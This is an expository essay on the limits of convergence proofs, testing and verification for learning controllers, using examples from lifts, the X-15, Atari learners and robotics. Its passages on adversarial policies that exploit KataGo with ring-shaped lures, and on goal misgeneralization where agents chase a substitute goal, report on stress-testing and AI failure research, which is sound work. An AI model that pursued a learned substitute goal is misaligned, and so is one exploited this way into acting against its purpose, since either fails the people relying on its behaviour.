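In an earlier report with the same title, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) concluded that the physical system would "eventually become unstable" and that these algorithms could not be used for practical control. The 1985 article claimed only that instability was likely if engineers used the algorithms exactly as published. This narrower conclusion is better supported, since the simulations also included a case that stayed stable. Still, the counterexample showed that a correct proof could give false confidence about almost any real machine. Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985) made the related point that even small neglected delays could destroy a property on which many of the proofs relied.

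### Repairs to adaptive control

*A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021) explains that the drift resembles windup, in which a controller keeps accumulating an error it cannot remove. Many repairs add a correction to the update rule. One version makes the estimate leak slowly back towards zero, which can stop the drift. In the worked case, however, once x is close to zero, the leak can make k sink below 4, and x will start to grow again.

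Another repair confines the estimate to a fixed range. If the engineer caps k at 10 in the worked case, the system stays stable and the push holds x at about 0.17. The cap has to lie between 4 and 12.6, so the engineer must know something about both θ and the motor. In *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues (2013) proved that confining the parameters keeps the whole system bounded for a class of neglected dynamics that includes Rohrs's example. Their result holds for any reference signal, whereas many earlier repairs worked only near the intended behaviour or needed informative signals. In *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues applied the same approach to a wider class of machines, with flight control as the intended use.

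*Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2026) extends these results by proving stability for a broad class of nonlinear machines with random noise, provided that the part the model omits is small enough compared with the size of the signals. The omitted part can include the error of a neural network that stands in for the true machine. The theorem guarantees that a safe limit on this error exists, but the limit depends on properties of the machine, and an engineer would have to show that the network's error stays below it in every state the machine might reach.

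### The X-15 accident

On 15 November 1967, the third X-15, an experimental rocket aircraft, broke up over California and killed its pilot, Michael Adams. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) called it the first and only aerospace accident to kill the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

That system, the MH-96, adjusted its gain, which set how strongly the control surfaces responded. It monitored the frequencies where instability was likely, lowering the gain when oscillation appeared and raising it otherwise. It was designed to keep the gain as high as possible throughout the flight, and therefore to operate close to the edge of stability. Pilots generally rated the third X-15 at least as highly as the other two, which had fixed gains.

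Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstructed the flight in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. A minute after launch, the motor of an experiment on the right wing began arcing and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes. Warning lights came on, and the aircraft slowly turned away from its heading. Ground controllers had evidence of trouble but kept telling Adams that the flight looked good. The aircraft then entered a spin at about five times the speed of sound.

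Adams came out of the spin into an upside-down dive. According to NASA's *Michael J. Adams*, he had a good chance of recovering from it. Seven seconds later, the MH-96 began to oscillate, swinging the control surfaces to their limits as fast as they could move. The aircraft started to break up 17 seconds after that. Barshi and colleagues concluded that the oscillation produced the forces that destroyed it.

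They also listed many other causes. Nobody had tested the experiment's motor for high altitude. An important instrument had two display modes that were easy to confuse, and Adams apparently forgot to disengage the MH-96 when he switched to manual control. They thought ground control could very likely have saved the aircraft by abandoning the mission early. The original accident board put more weight on distraction, a misread display and possible vertigo.

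The MH-96 came before the stability proofs of the late 1970s, so its accident does not show a proven controller failing. It resembles Rohrs's example only in that feedback became unstable under conditions the design did not handle. Engineers already knew that the MH-96 tended to oscillate near its maximum gain but, according to NASA (2015), considered this harmless on its own. NASA also found that mathematical methods available at the time could explain the oscillation, and warned that designers who relied only on simulation might have missed it.

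In their 2008 conference paper *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky simulated the aircraft with both the MH-96 and a modern adaptive controller. They represented the electrical fault as a sudden 80% loss of effectiveness in the right-hand control surface. The simulated aircraft drifted off its heading, spun and began to oscillate with the MH-96, but recovered and completed the manoeuvre with the modern controller. Their 2010 article, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited*, describes a design based on a Lyapunov function that also accounts for limits on how far the control surfaces can move.

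The conference paper's claim that modern controllers would have flown all 200 or so X-15 flights safely goes well beyond the evidence. The simulated fault was a loss of effectiveness, one of the uncertainties the new controller was designed to handle. The simulation did not reproduce the excessive wing-rocking before the spin or Adams's recovery from it, and it could not test how Adams would have responded to a misleading display. The simulation is good evidence that a controller with a proof would have coped better with one particular fault, but the proof would not have covered the untested motor or the decisions on the ground.

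### Which condition to watch

Theorists can answer that a list of broken conditions is still useful, because it tells an engineer what to monitor. The control theorist Åström took this view in a commentary printed with the article by Rohrs and colleagues. He attributed the slow drift to uninformative data. With a constant reference signal, the data can determine only one parameter, but the controller was adjusting two, so disturbances could push the two parameters along a line of equally good combinations. Following the rule "don't fit a model to bad data", he suggested monitoring how informative the signals are. If they are not informative enough, the engineer can add a test signal or switch adaptation off.

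This is a strong reply to the slow drift, because the output looked settled while the parameter was moving. The tracking error alone would have given an engineer no warning, but an engineer who knew the proof's conditions would also have watched the parameter. In the worked case, switching adaptation off at k = 8.12 would have left x at 0.24 for as long as the push lasted.

Some conditions cannot be monitored in this way. A lift's owner can compare this week's traffic with last month's, but cannot tell from the call buttons how many people are waiting at each one. Monitoring also has to lead to a response that works in time. The MH-96 was built around a monitor for oscillation, but on Adams's last flight the oscillation continued until the aircraft broke up.

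## Whether actions settle when average performance has settled

Experiments on several kinds of learner show that a learner's average score can stop changing while its choices keep changing, sometimes at every update. A steady average is therefore not enough to show that a lift controller has settled on what to do in each state, even if the average wait has stayed the same for months.

### Greedy actions that change after one update

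In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) measured how fast the greedy policy changes in two learners that play Atari video games. DoubleDQN is a standard form of Q-learning with a neural network, and R2D2 is a larger system that has a memory and learns from 192 copies of the game at once. Both keep a target network, which is an older copy of the main network. When this copy was exactly one update behind, the researchers gave both networks the same batch of past game states and counted how often their preferred actions differed.

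Across 15 games, a single update changed the greedy action in about 9% of states for DoubleDQN and 6% for R2D2. Schaul and colleagues named this rapid change policy churn. Each DoubleDQN update used 32 recorded steps from a store of up to a million, so nearly all the states where the greedy action changed had played no part in the update. When they asked more than 50 practitioners, including three of the inventors of the original algorithm, how many updates it would take to change the greedy action in 10% of states, the median guess was 1,000.

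DoubleDQN's choice of actions kept changing after its score had levelled off. Late in training on Pong, a simple table-tennis game, its play was arguably optimal, yet each update still changed the greedy action in about 5% of states. At that rate, the greedy action in an average state changes about once every 20 updates, or about every five seconds of play.

These learners do not meet the conditions of the Q-learning theorem, because they use neural networks and their step sizes do not shrink. On Catch, a toy game in which a paddle catches a falling ball, cutting the step size to a tenth during training reduced the later churn. On Pong, the churn eventually seemed to fade if the learner made no random moves. Low churn does not show that a learner plays well, since on Freeway the two runs out of three that collapsed to a score of zero had much less churn than the run that learned to play well.

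### What causes the churn

Most of the learner's swaps were not between equivalent buttons, although many Atari games have buttons that do the same thing. Schaul and colleagues tested whether such buttons explained the churn by giving R2D2 all 18 possible actions in every game, including games that need only a few, and the amount of churn hardly changed.

They also tested whether the learner's changing behaviour caused the churn. They trained DoubleDQN normally for 50 million frames, then continued training it on data from the policy it had reached by then. The churn persisted, even when they replaced the learner's moving targets with the returns this fixed policy had earned. It fell sharply only when they froze enough of the network that the part still learning was linear.

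The researchers hypothesize that the results occur because each update to a deep network can alter the estimates for all states and actions, and because the updates are noisy. A table avoids the first problem because an update alters only one entry. This is the most plausible account of the results.

Small action gaps make the problem worse. When Schaul and colleagues used a variant of the algorithm that artificially lowers the values of inferior actions, the gaps grew and the churn fell substantially. In Catch, where they could calculate the true values, most changes late in training occurred in states where the best actions were exactly tied, typically while the ball was still high. Changes became steadily rarer in states where the next move determined whether the ball was caught.

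This is consistent with the finding about equivalent buttons, because two buttons with different effects can still be equally good at a particular moment. For example, moving left is as good as moving right if there is plenty of time to move back.

Turning off random exploration does not remove the churn. In many Atari games, DoubleDQN learned well without random moves because changes in its highest-valued actions gave it enough variety. In most games, its performance collapsed only when the researchers also made it choose actions with the target network, which changed once every 7,500 updates. Refreshing the acting copy about every 1,000 updates preserved most of the churn's benefit for exploration. If the Atari results carry over, a lift could therefore learn at every decision but keep its behaviour fixed for about 1,000 updates at a time, with little loss of exploration.

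### Attempts to reduce churn

Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, describe how churn in the value network and churn in the policy network can increase each other in actor-critic methods. An update to the value network also shifts its estimates for states outside the training batch. The policy network then moves towards actions that look better under the shifted estimates, and those actions are used to compute the targets for the next value update.

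Their remedy is to draw a second batch of states at each update and penalise changes to the network's outputs on those states. This reduced churn in all the main types of learner they tested and usually improved the score. On a simulated four-legged robot, a learner with networks four times the usual width scored about 4,900 with the penalty and 3,000 without it. On one of six maze tasks, however, the version that penalised policy changes scored slightly lower than the original.

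Churn can also grow as training continues. Tang, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) studied networks that learn a sequence of different tasks in *Mitigating Plasticity Loss in Continual Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Churn*. Such networks gradually lose their ability to learn, and the researchers found that churn increases at the same time. They attribute this to the network's responses to different states becoming more alike, so that a correction for one state disturbs many others. Their version of the penalty improved learning across 24 environments and outperformed related methods in most of them. *Mitigating Plasticity Loss through Architectural Design in Continual Learning* (2026) proposes changing the network instead, by mixing a fixed pathway with a learned one.

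All this work aims mainly to improve learning. A penalty makes each change smaller but does not limit how often the preferred action may change in a given state. The 2025 result suggests that a lift that must adapt to new tenants for years could behave more erratically as it ages.

### Bad spells that grow longer

Churn is hard to see in the score because many of the swaps lower it only slightly. Other learners return to clearly inferior behaviour for long periods, even though their average loss goes to zero. Boone and Gaujal identified this problem in 2023 and introduced a measure for it, the regret of exploration. In *Logarithmic regret of exploration in average reward Markov decision processes* (2025), they extended the measure and found a simpler remedy.

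The learners they study keep one policy for a stretch of time, called an episode, then review it. At each review they choose the policy that would be best under the most favourable assumptions consistent with their data. An exploration time is a moment when the learner drops a policy that is optimal from its current state for one that may take an inferior action. If tᵢ is the i-th exploration time, the regret of exploration over a window of T steps is

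RegExp(T) = lim sup (as i → ∞) of the expected loss between tᵢ and tᵢ + T

The "lim sup" is the highest level to which the expected loss keeps returning, however late one looks. Ordinary regret adds up losses from the start, so a long period of poor performance can go unnoticed in the total. This measure covers only the period after exploration begins.

Most algorithms of this kind use a doubling rule, under which an episode ends only when the number of times some action has been tried in some state has doubled. In the earlier example, the average rewards of the two actions differ by 0.1, and rewards have a standard deviation of 1. At step t, the learner adds an allowance of √(ln t / n) to the average reward of an action it has tried n times. If its averages are accurate and the allowance for the better action is negligible, the worse action looks best whenever it has been tried fewer than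 100 × ln t times.

At the millionth step, that threshold is about 1,380. Suppose the learner reviews its choice then, having tried the worse action just under 1,380 times. It switches to the worse action and, under the doubling rule, repeats it about 1,380 times before the next review. The next such spell begins around step 10¹² and lasts twice as long. The average loss per step still goes to zero, because the time between spells grows much faster than their length.

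At the decision rate in Crites and Barto's simulation, a lift would reach its millionth decision after about 73 days and then make the worse choice for nearly two and a half hours. The next such spell would not come for about 200,000 years, so for this lift it matters less that the spells get longer than that one long spell can follow months of good service. But a real controller has many states and actions, and each can cause its own spells.

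Later spells eventually outlast any window T, so the regret of exploration grows in proportion to T. Boone and Gaujal prove that this happens under any rule where the number of new tries needed to end an episode grows without limit, provided the policies do not take actions with vanishingly small probabilities.

The new rule ends an episode when the number of tries has grown by a fraction f(t), which shrinks over time. In the experiments, f(t) was √(ln t / t), with small variations. At the millionth step, this fraction is about 0.4%, so the learner reviews its policy after six tries of the worse action instead of 1,380. By step 100 million, it reviews its policy after a single try.

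Frequent reviews help because the learner gains much more information from a few tries of a rarely used action than from a few tries of a familiar one. The allowance for the rare action falls quickly, while the estimate for the familiar action hardly changes. The inferior policy therefore soon stops looking best, and the regret of exploration grows only with the logarithm of T. Extending the window from 1,000 steps to a million only doubles regret that grows logarithmically, whereas it would multiply linear regret by 1,000.

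The guarantee on total regret weakens only slightly, by a factor of log log T, and total regret in the experiments was somewhat lower than before. But the theorem requires either that every policy eventually visits every state or that the designer knows which transitions are possible, and it limits only the expected loss after an exploration time. Boone and Gaujal note that long bad spells can still occur, and one of their plotted runs contains some.

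### Bursting in adaptive control

Adaptive controllers can also have bursts of bad behaviour after a long quiet period, even without deliberate exploration. Anderson (1985), in *Adaptive Systems, Lack of Persistency of Excitation and Bursting Phenomena*, traced these bursts to the lack of informative data while a system is quiet. Without that data, the controller's estimates can drift with no visible effect on the output. Once they drift far enough, the system becomes unstable and the output suddenly grows. The large signals then supply the missing information, the controller corrects its estimates, and the system becomes quiet again.

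The plant x′ = θx + u, with θ = 5 and an adaptation gain of 1, can reproduce this if the estimate k leaks towards zero at 1% per second. With x starting at 1 as before, k climbs to about 8 within a few seconds. The leak brings k down to 4, the edge of stability, after about 70 seconds. By then x is almost zero and the controller appears to be working perfectly.

Adding a constant push of one millionth causes a tiny deviation, which starts to grow once k falls below 4. About 25 seconds later x reaches nearly 0.9. This drives k back above 4 and ends the burst. Smaller bursts follow until x settles near 0.2.

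The controller's response also drifts during the quiet period. At x = 0.01, the controller applies u = −0.09 when k is 8, but only −0.05 when k is 4.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

Even if every controller settled, two with the same average performance could settle on different actions, as Crites and Barto's four networks sometimes did. Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with two modern algorithms on 18 simulated control tasks, with ten training runs for each. Both algorithms earned high rewards, but different runs produced very different policies.

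On one task, a two-legged "cheetah" has to run. The researchers started three trained policies from the same position. One began with a small hop, another walked, and the third made a medium hop followed by a larger jump.

Replicable learners must produce identical policies in most pairs of runs, but the guarantees mostly cover learners that use tables or linear estimates. Hussing and colleagues require only that the policies be similar. Their method makes the policy more random wherever the learner's value estimates are unreliable, which pulls all runs towards choosing actions uniformly at random there. It uses the disagreement between two value networks within each run as a proxy for the disagreement between runs.

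Suppose two runs' estimates differ by up to 1 in some state, and the designer wants the divergence between their policies to be at most 0.2. The theorem behind the method then sets the temperature, which controls randomness, at 10. At that temperature, a run that estimates one action to be better than another by 1 chooses it only 52.5% of the time. The two runs have similar policies, but an observer can predict the actions of either only slightly better than chance. As the runs' estimates get closer, the temperature can fall and the choices become less random.

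In the experiments, the method reduced the divergence between runs by a factor of about 100. At the strictest setting, one algorithm lost about 5% of its reward and the other more than 10%. The actions that different runs actually took also became closer, so added randomness alone does not explain the improvement. For example, all three cheetahs now started with a wide jump. On more complex tasks, the differences between runs often remained substantial.

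### Play that converges only on average

When several learners affect one another, their actions may never settle, even if a proof about their averages holds. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. The only equilibrium is for both players to choose heads or tails at random with equal probability.

Suppose two players of matching pennies each respond to whichever side the opponent has shown more often so far, and keep their previous choice if the totals are equal. Robinson proved in 1951 that this kind of learning makes the shares of each action converge to equilibrium in every two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss. But if both players start with heads, the first player shows heads 3 times, then tails 10 times, heads 18 times and tails 26 times, and each later run is eight rounds longer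 than the last. Around the millionth round, the player repeats the same side about 4,000 times before switching, although its overall share of heads stays within about 0.1 percentage points of 50%.

Someone who knows the rule and the history can predict every move in this example. Knowing only that the shares have converged to 50% makes it impossible to predict the next move better than chance, although guessing that it will repeat the last one would almost always be right.

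Other learning rules make long-range prediction much harder. In *Chaos in Learning a Simple Two-Person Game*, Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002) studied two rock-paper-scissors players who gradually shift towards actions that have done well. From some starting points, the players' probabilities of choosing each action follow chaotic paths, so a tiny error about the starting point eventually makes a forecast useless. Vehicles competing for the same gap in traffic may be closer to these players than lift cars that share one goal are.

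### Which changes matter

Swaps between actions of nearly equal value matter little to an owner who cares only about reward, and the churn on Pong had no visible effect on the score. Bursts and long spells of inferior choices are more serious because they can do harm before they show up in a long-run average.

Predictability requires a different test. A learning vehicle might meet an oncoming car in a narrow street. Going first and giving way may be equally good for the vehicle, provided that the other driver does the opposite. Switching between them would then not change its expected reward, but the other driver needs to know which one to expect. If the vehicle's preference can flip at any update, having met it yesterday does little to help the driver predict what it will do today.

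Conversely, a controller that performs poorly can be easy to predict. Under the doubling rule, the lift in the earlier example repeats the worse action for more than two hours, and an engineer who reads its current policy can predict each of those choices. Boone and Gaujal's rule shortens this period but allows the policy to change more often, so the engineer's prediction may become outdated sooner.

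When actions are nearly equal in value, a designer can make the choice steadier, with a modest loss in value, by keeping the old action until another leads by a set margin. With accurate estimates, a discount factor of 0.99 and a margin of 0.01, the total loss is at most 1. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, that is 1% of the possible range of values. The margin has to exceed the noise in the estimated difference between the actions, or the choice will keep switching.

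## Whether a policy fixed before use is predictable

Policy churn, parameter drift and bursting happen only while a controller is learning. Many engineers therefore stop the learning before the controller goes into service, as Crites and Barto did with their simulated lifts. The controller then takes no exploratory actions while passengers are using the lifts, and the building's traffic cannot change the policy.

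Fixing the policy before use answers the large part of Matthias's case that depends on learning in use. A frozen policy is a fixed function from states to actions, so an engineer can enter any exact state and compute the action without a convergence proof. The engineer can also reproduce faults without one. After a passenger's half-hour wait, the engineer can replay the recorded states, find the decisions that sent cars past the 34th floor, and check whether a corrected policy would have stopped a car there.

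To replay a fixed policy's behaviour, the engineer also has to keep the software and hardware the same, and the random numbers too if the policy makes random choices. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, explain that different programs running the same network can give slightly different outputs, because they round numbers and may do the arithmetic in a different order. These differences rarely matter, but they can change the action when two actions are almost tied.

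Even if an engineer can compute the action in any given state, nobody knows in advance which states will occur. In Crites and Barto's building, the state at any future time depends on which buttons people press before then and where the controller's earlier decisions have left the elevator cars. Checking every possible state, at a million per second, would take about a billion years.

### Small differences that grow

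Forecasts start from measurements, which are never exact. If small errors stay small, a rough measurement is enough to predict what a frozen policy will do. Young and Pugeault (2024) tested whether such errors stay small in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained three widely used algorithms (SAC, TD3 and Dreamer V3) on seven control tasks in a deterministic simulator, three times each. They then shifted the starting state by 10⁻⁴ and measured how quickly the new run separated from the original over 1,000 steps.

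Their measure was the maximal Lyapunov exponent, λ, which is different from a Lyapunov function. A small separation between two runs is roughly proportional to e^(λt) after t steps, so nearby runs move apart if λ is positive and come together if it is negative.

On three simple tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, SAC and TD3 had negative exponents. On four tasks with simulated legged robots, all three algorithms had positive exponents. With no controller acting, the exponent was zero, so the trained policies caused the divergence. For Dreamer V3 on a walking task, the exponent was 0.16. At that rate, a difference of 10⁻⁴ in the starting state grows to 1 in about 57 steps, and measuring that state a thousand times more accurately would extend the forecast by only about 43 steps.

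Young and Pugeault describe such runs as "only replicable given the exact same starting state". An engineer with a perfect record can reproduce all the robot's movements afterwards, but could not have predicted them from sensor readings.

The robot can still stay upright despite this. The paths stay within a limited region, and the policies scored well on average. An observer may be able to predict that the robot will still be walking in a minute without knowing where its left knee will be. But some of the tiny shifts led to much lower total rewards, so performance was not always predictable either.

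The reward is part of the cause. In *GIFT* (2026), Young and Pugeault note that the reward for a walking humanoid depends only on the height, angle and speed of its torso, so the policy can let everything else vary. To correct this, they record the policy's best run, then train it further with a new reward for staying close to that run. Their 2024 paper used a different remedy, penalising Dreamer V3 when its predictions of the future spread apart.

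| Policy | λ | Steps for a difference of 10⁻⁴ to reach 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Dreamer V3, two-legged walker | 0.161 | 57 |
| The same with the 2024 penalty | 0.141 | 66 |
| SAC, walking humanoid | 0.192 | 48 |
| The same after the 2026 retraining | 0.0034 | 2,700 |

The humanoid's reward rose slightly after retraining, so greater predictability did not reduce performance in that case. Young and Pugeault's figures show that the exponent fell about tenfold for SAC. For PPO it fell about threefold at best and rose on one task, although they say it fell about tenfold for both algorithms. The exponents are measured from sampled starting states, so they are not guarantees.

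### Go programs and unusual opponents

KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go, learned by playing against itself and searches through possible continuations before each move. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The opponent won over 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, and 72% even when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move. Human amateurs can beat this opponent. The opponent beats KataGo by luring it into forming a ring-shaped group of stones, which KataGo then fails to protect from capture. Human experts learned this strategy and used it to beat several top programs without a computer's help.

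Wang and colleagues point out that idealised versions of self-play provably converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. KataGo's training was a finite approximation of that process. Because its policy was frozen, the weakness was reproducible, which helps anyone repairing it, but the attackers could also practise against an unchanging opponent.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three repairs. KataGo's developer had already tried one, starting a small share of the training games from ring positions. The repaired program never lost to the original attacker, but a new attacker beat the December 2023 version in 91% of games with a completely different trick. Another used a larger ring to beat the May 2024 version in 56% of games, even when that version searched 65,536 positions per move.

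For the next repair, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The final program usually beat all the earlier attackers. But a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computation used to train the program, won 81% of games against it at a moderate search setting. The last repair used a different type of neural network, and ring attacks beat that version too.

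Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play leaves weaknesses in place, because an opponent of the same strength and style may never create the positions that expose them. This is plausible, and it explains why an excellent record against ordinary opponents gave so little warning. But the attackers were searching for faults, which passengers do not do, so a lift would meet its worst states only by chance.

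### Wrong goals in new settings

A change of setting can expose a fault in a policy even without an opponent. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a program on CoinRun, a video game in which a character avoids obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the character still avoided the obstacles skilfully but usually ran past the coin to the end. In another test, they trained a program to reach a yellow line in a maze and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time.

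Convergence could not have prevented this. During training, the coin was always at the end, so "go to the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward and both policies were optimal. When policies tie, a convergence proof does not show which one the learner will reach.

The same limit applies to a table. If a simulator never produces a conference on the 34th floor, the table's entries for that situation keep their starting values, however accurate the other entries become. The Q-learning theorem does not cover this case. A neural network's estimates for the conference would change, but only as a side effect of updates for other situations.

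Rare visits may not be enough either. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies the case where only a share α of training levels reveal the difference between the intended goal and a substitute. If the total reward in each level lies between 0 and 1, a policy that follows the substitute everywhere averages at most α less reward than the best policy. So if 1% of levels are revealing and training stops within 0.01 of the best possible average, the policy may fail in every revealing level.

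The share of revealing levels a learner needs varies widely. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of levels greatly improved results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that a program trained with coins placed throughout the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere. But in two of the three maze tasks used by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, standard training kept producing the wrong goal until about 10% of levels were revealing.

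Training can also focus on the levels where the current policy falls furthest short of the best possible reward. In theory, a policy that comes within ε of the optimum for this kind of training loses at most ε on any mix of the levels considered. In a maze where cheese is usually in one corner, the method worked even when only 1% of levels were revealing. In a task with keys and chests, one version did worse than standard training because it estimated the best possible reward badly. The designer must also be able to generate the revealing levels, which requires some idea of what might happen in use.

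Behaviour in new settings can still be predictable. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 programs to reach objects of particular colours and shapes in mazes, then offered each program 276 pairs of objects. Training had never required a choice between two objects. For each program, a single score per object predicted which object in a pair the program would choose more often, with 90% accuracy on pairs not used to calculate the scores.

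Brown and Young also predicted preferences from training history alone, using a simple model of how training changes the value of each colour and shape. They fitted the model to programs trained on one goal, and it successfully predicted the preferences of programs trained on two goals in sequence. This is the best evidence here against the view that a learned policy is unpredictable outside its training. However, the mazes are very simple, and the predictions depend on observed regularities, which a convergence proof does not provide.

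### A search that converges too late

KataGo's search raises a further problem for the frozen-policy reply, because a searching program's action depends on how long it searches. UCT, a tree-search method from 2006, provably converges to the best action, but Coquelin and Munos (2007) showed in *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* that this can take astronomically long.

UCT runs many trials through a tree of possible action sequences. At each fork, it takes the action with the highest score:

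average reward so far + √(2 ln p / n)

Here p is the number of trials that have reached the fork, and n is the number that went on to take this action. The second term is a bonus for actions that UCT has rarely tried. It keeps growing as p increases if n stays the same, so UCT tries every action at every fork infinitely often, and its average loss per trial goes to zero.

Coquelin and Munos's example works like a corridor with, say, 25 forks. At each fork, the program can leave or continue. Leaving at the first fork earns 0.96, leaving at the second earns 0.92, and so on down to 0 at the last. The best plan is to continue at all 25, which earns 1, but until a trial reaches the end, going further always looks worse than leaving.

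Until then, leaving has the higher average at every fork. UCT therefore continues only when the bonus for continuing is larger, which happens only when it has continued at that fork less often than it has left. Each fork gets at most half as many trials as the one before, so at least 2²³ trials, or about 8.4 million, must pass through the second fork before any trial can reach the end.

At the first fork, the average for continuing is at least 0.04 lower than the average for leaving, so the bonus for continuing must be at least 0.04. With n = 8.4 million, ln p must then be at least 6,700, which means p has more than 2,900 digits. Checking every path in the tree would take only 2²⁵ trials, or about 34 million.

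This calculation uses only the bonus at the first fork. Coquelin and Munos apply the same step repeatedly and get a tower of exponentials. Their proof contained an oversight, which Orseau and Munos (2024) corrected in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*. For a variant of UCT with a larger bonus, they put the minimum at 2¹⁰²⁴ trials for a corridor of 25 forks. They also proved that the search rule of AlphaGo and its successors can have a similar problem, assuming that the network rates both actions as equally promising.

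Few real problems are likely to look like this corridor. *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012) objects that such worst cases do not explain why UCT does well in Go with a limited number of trials. The objection is fair, but the convergence proof does not explain that success either, since it applies equally to the corridor and Go. Coquelin and Munos proposed a safer rule with larger bonuses near the start of the tree, but it wastes many trials on easy problems.

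### What formal verification can prove

An engineer can prove a property of every state in a region instead of guessing which states will occur. A verifier takes a network, a region of inputs and a property, and tries either to prove that the property holds throughout the region or to find a counterexample.

Many verifiers calculate limits on each neuron's output and pass them through the network. Suppose two neurons both output x, which lies between 0 and 1, and the network subtracts one output from the other. The result is always 0, but the limits allow anything from −1 to 1 because they do not reflect that both neurons depend on the same x. Splitting the range of x into ten equal pieces narrows the limits on the result to −0.1 and 0.1. But with six inputs, splitting each range into ten would make a million pieces. The leading tool, α,β-CROWN, reduces the problem by using linear formulas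 as limits and splitting the input region step by step.

For a controller, the property usually concerns the network and the machine together. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes how to prove that a system reaches its target. The engineer picks a Lyapunov function and a box of states around the target, then takes the set of states in the box where the function is below some level. If the verifier proves that the function falls at every step from every state in this set, and that no step leaves the box, the system will stay in the set and approach the target.

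The networks and regions are still small:

- *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* (2025) uses controllers with two to four layers of eight neurons each. Its largest system is a drone that moves in two dimensions and has six state variables.
- *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) treats a similar drone within 0.4 metres of its target horizontally and 0.3 metres vertically. The wind may accelerate it by at most about 1/3,000 of gravity.
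- The control tasks in the 2026 verification competition include nine with between two and six state variables.

*Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) reports that one family of methods, which calculates every state a system might reach, is limited to networks with hundreds of neurons. Motion planners with millions of neurons are too large for these methods, so the paper adds a small verified controller that keeps the vehicle close to the planned path. Ladner and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem. Verifiers can also make mistakes, and the competition gives 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one.

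Proofs can cover much larger systems when raising one state variable never lowers the later value of any variable. If the only danger in such a system is that values become too high, checking the corner of a box of states where every variable is highest covers every other state in the box. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) uses this property to certify a network of oscillators with 13,659 state variables and a traffic model with 1,000.

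Verification can also address the sensitivity that Young and Pugeault found. In *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2026) train a controller along with a proof that nearby paths move closer together under a suitable notion of distance, so small measurement errors fade instead of growing. However, they warn that exact verification can be difficult to scale to large state spaces and deeper networks.

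A controller may still be safe when a proof fails. In *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026), the controller brought the system to its target from a larger region than the proof covered. Successful proofs depend on the model of the machine. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026), for example, requires the machine's dynamics to be known.

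For a lift controlled by a small network, a verifier could probably prove a rule about single decisions, for example that a car with room always stops for a call more than ten minutes old. A limit on the wait itself is much harder to prove, because the wait depends on every later call and on what all the cars do. The shortcut for traffic models may not help either, because more calls do not always mean a longer wait. An extra call on the 30th floor can bring a car closer to the executive on the 34th.

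## What testing and certification can establish

Even when nobody can prove a limit on how long passengers wait, an engineer can run the lifts and count the long waits. Testing works for a network of any size, and a test in the real building includes whatever the engineer's model leaves out. But showing that a failure is very rare takes a great many trials.

### The rule of three

Suppose a controller gets through n independent trials without a failure, and every trial has the same unknown probability p of failing. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value that brings this chance down to 5%:

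(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

If a system completes a number of independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about three divided by the number of trials. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the limit is about 0.3%. The same calculation works for continuous operation, with hours in place of trials.

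Crites and Barto's averages imply that none of the roughly 23,000 passengers in their test of the best learned controller waited half an hour. The rule of three gives a limit of 3/23,000, or about one passenger in 7,700. The real limit is higher because the waits are not independent: a fault that strands one passenger probably strands others on the same floor. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take at least 3 million passengers, or about 3,900 hours of simulated traffic. Their computer simulated 60,000 hours of training in four days, so at that speed the test would take about six hours.

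Aircraft have much stricter targets. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives the most often quoted target for civil airliners as less than one catastrophic failure in 10⁹ hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that only just met this target would have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years. By the rule of three, demonstrating this rate takes 3 × 10⁹ hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

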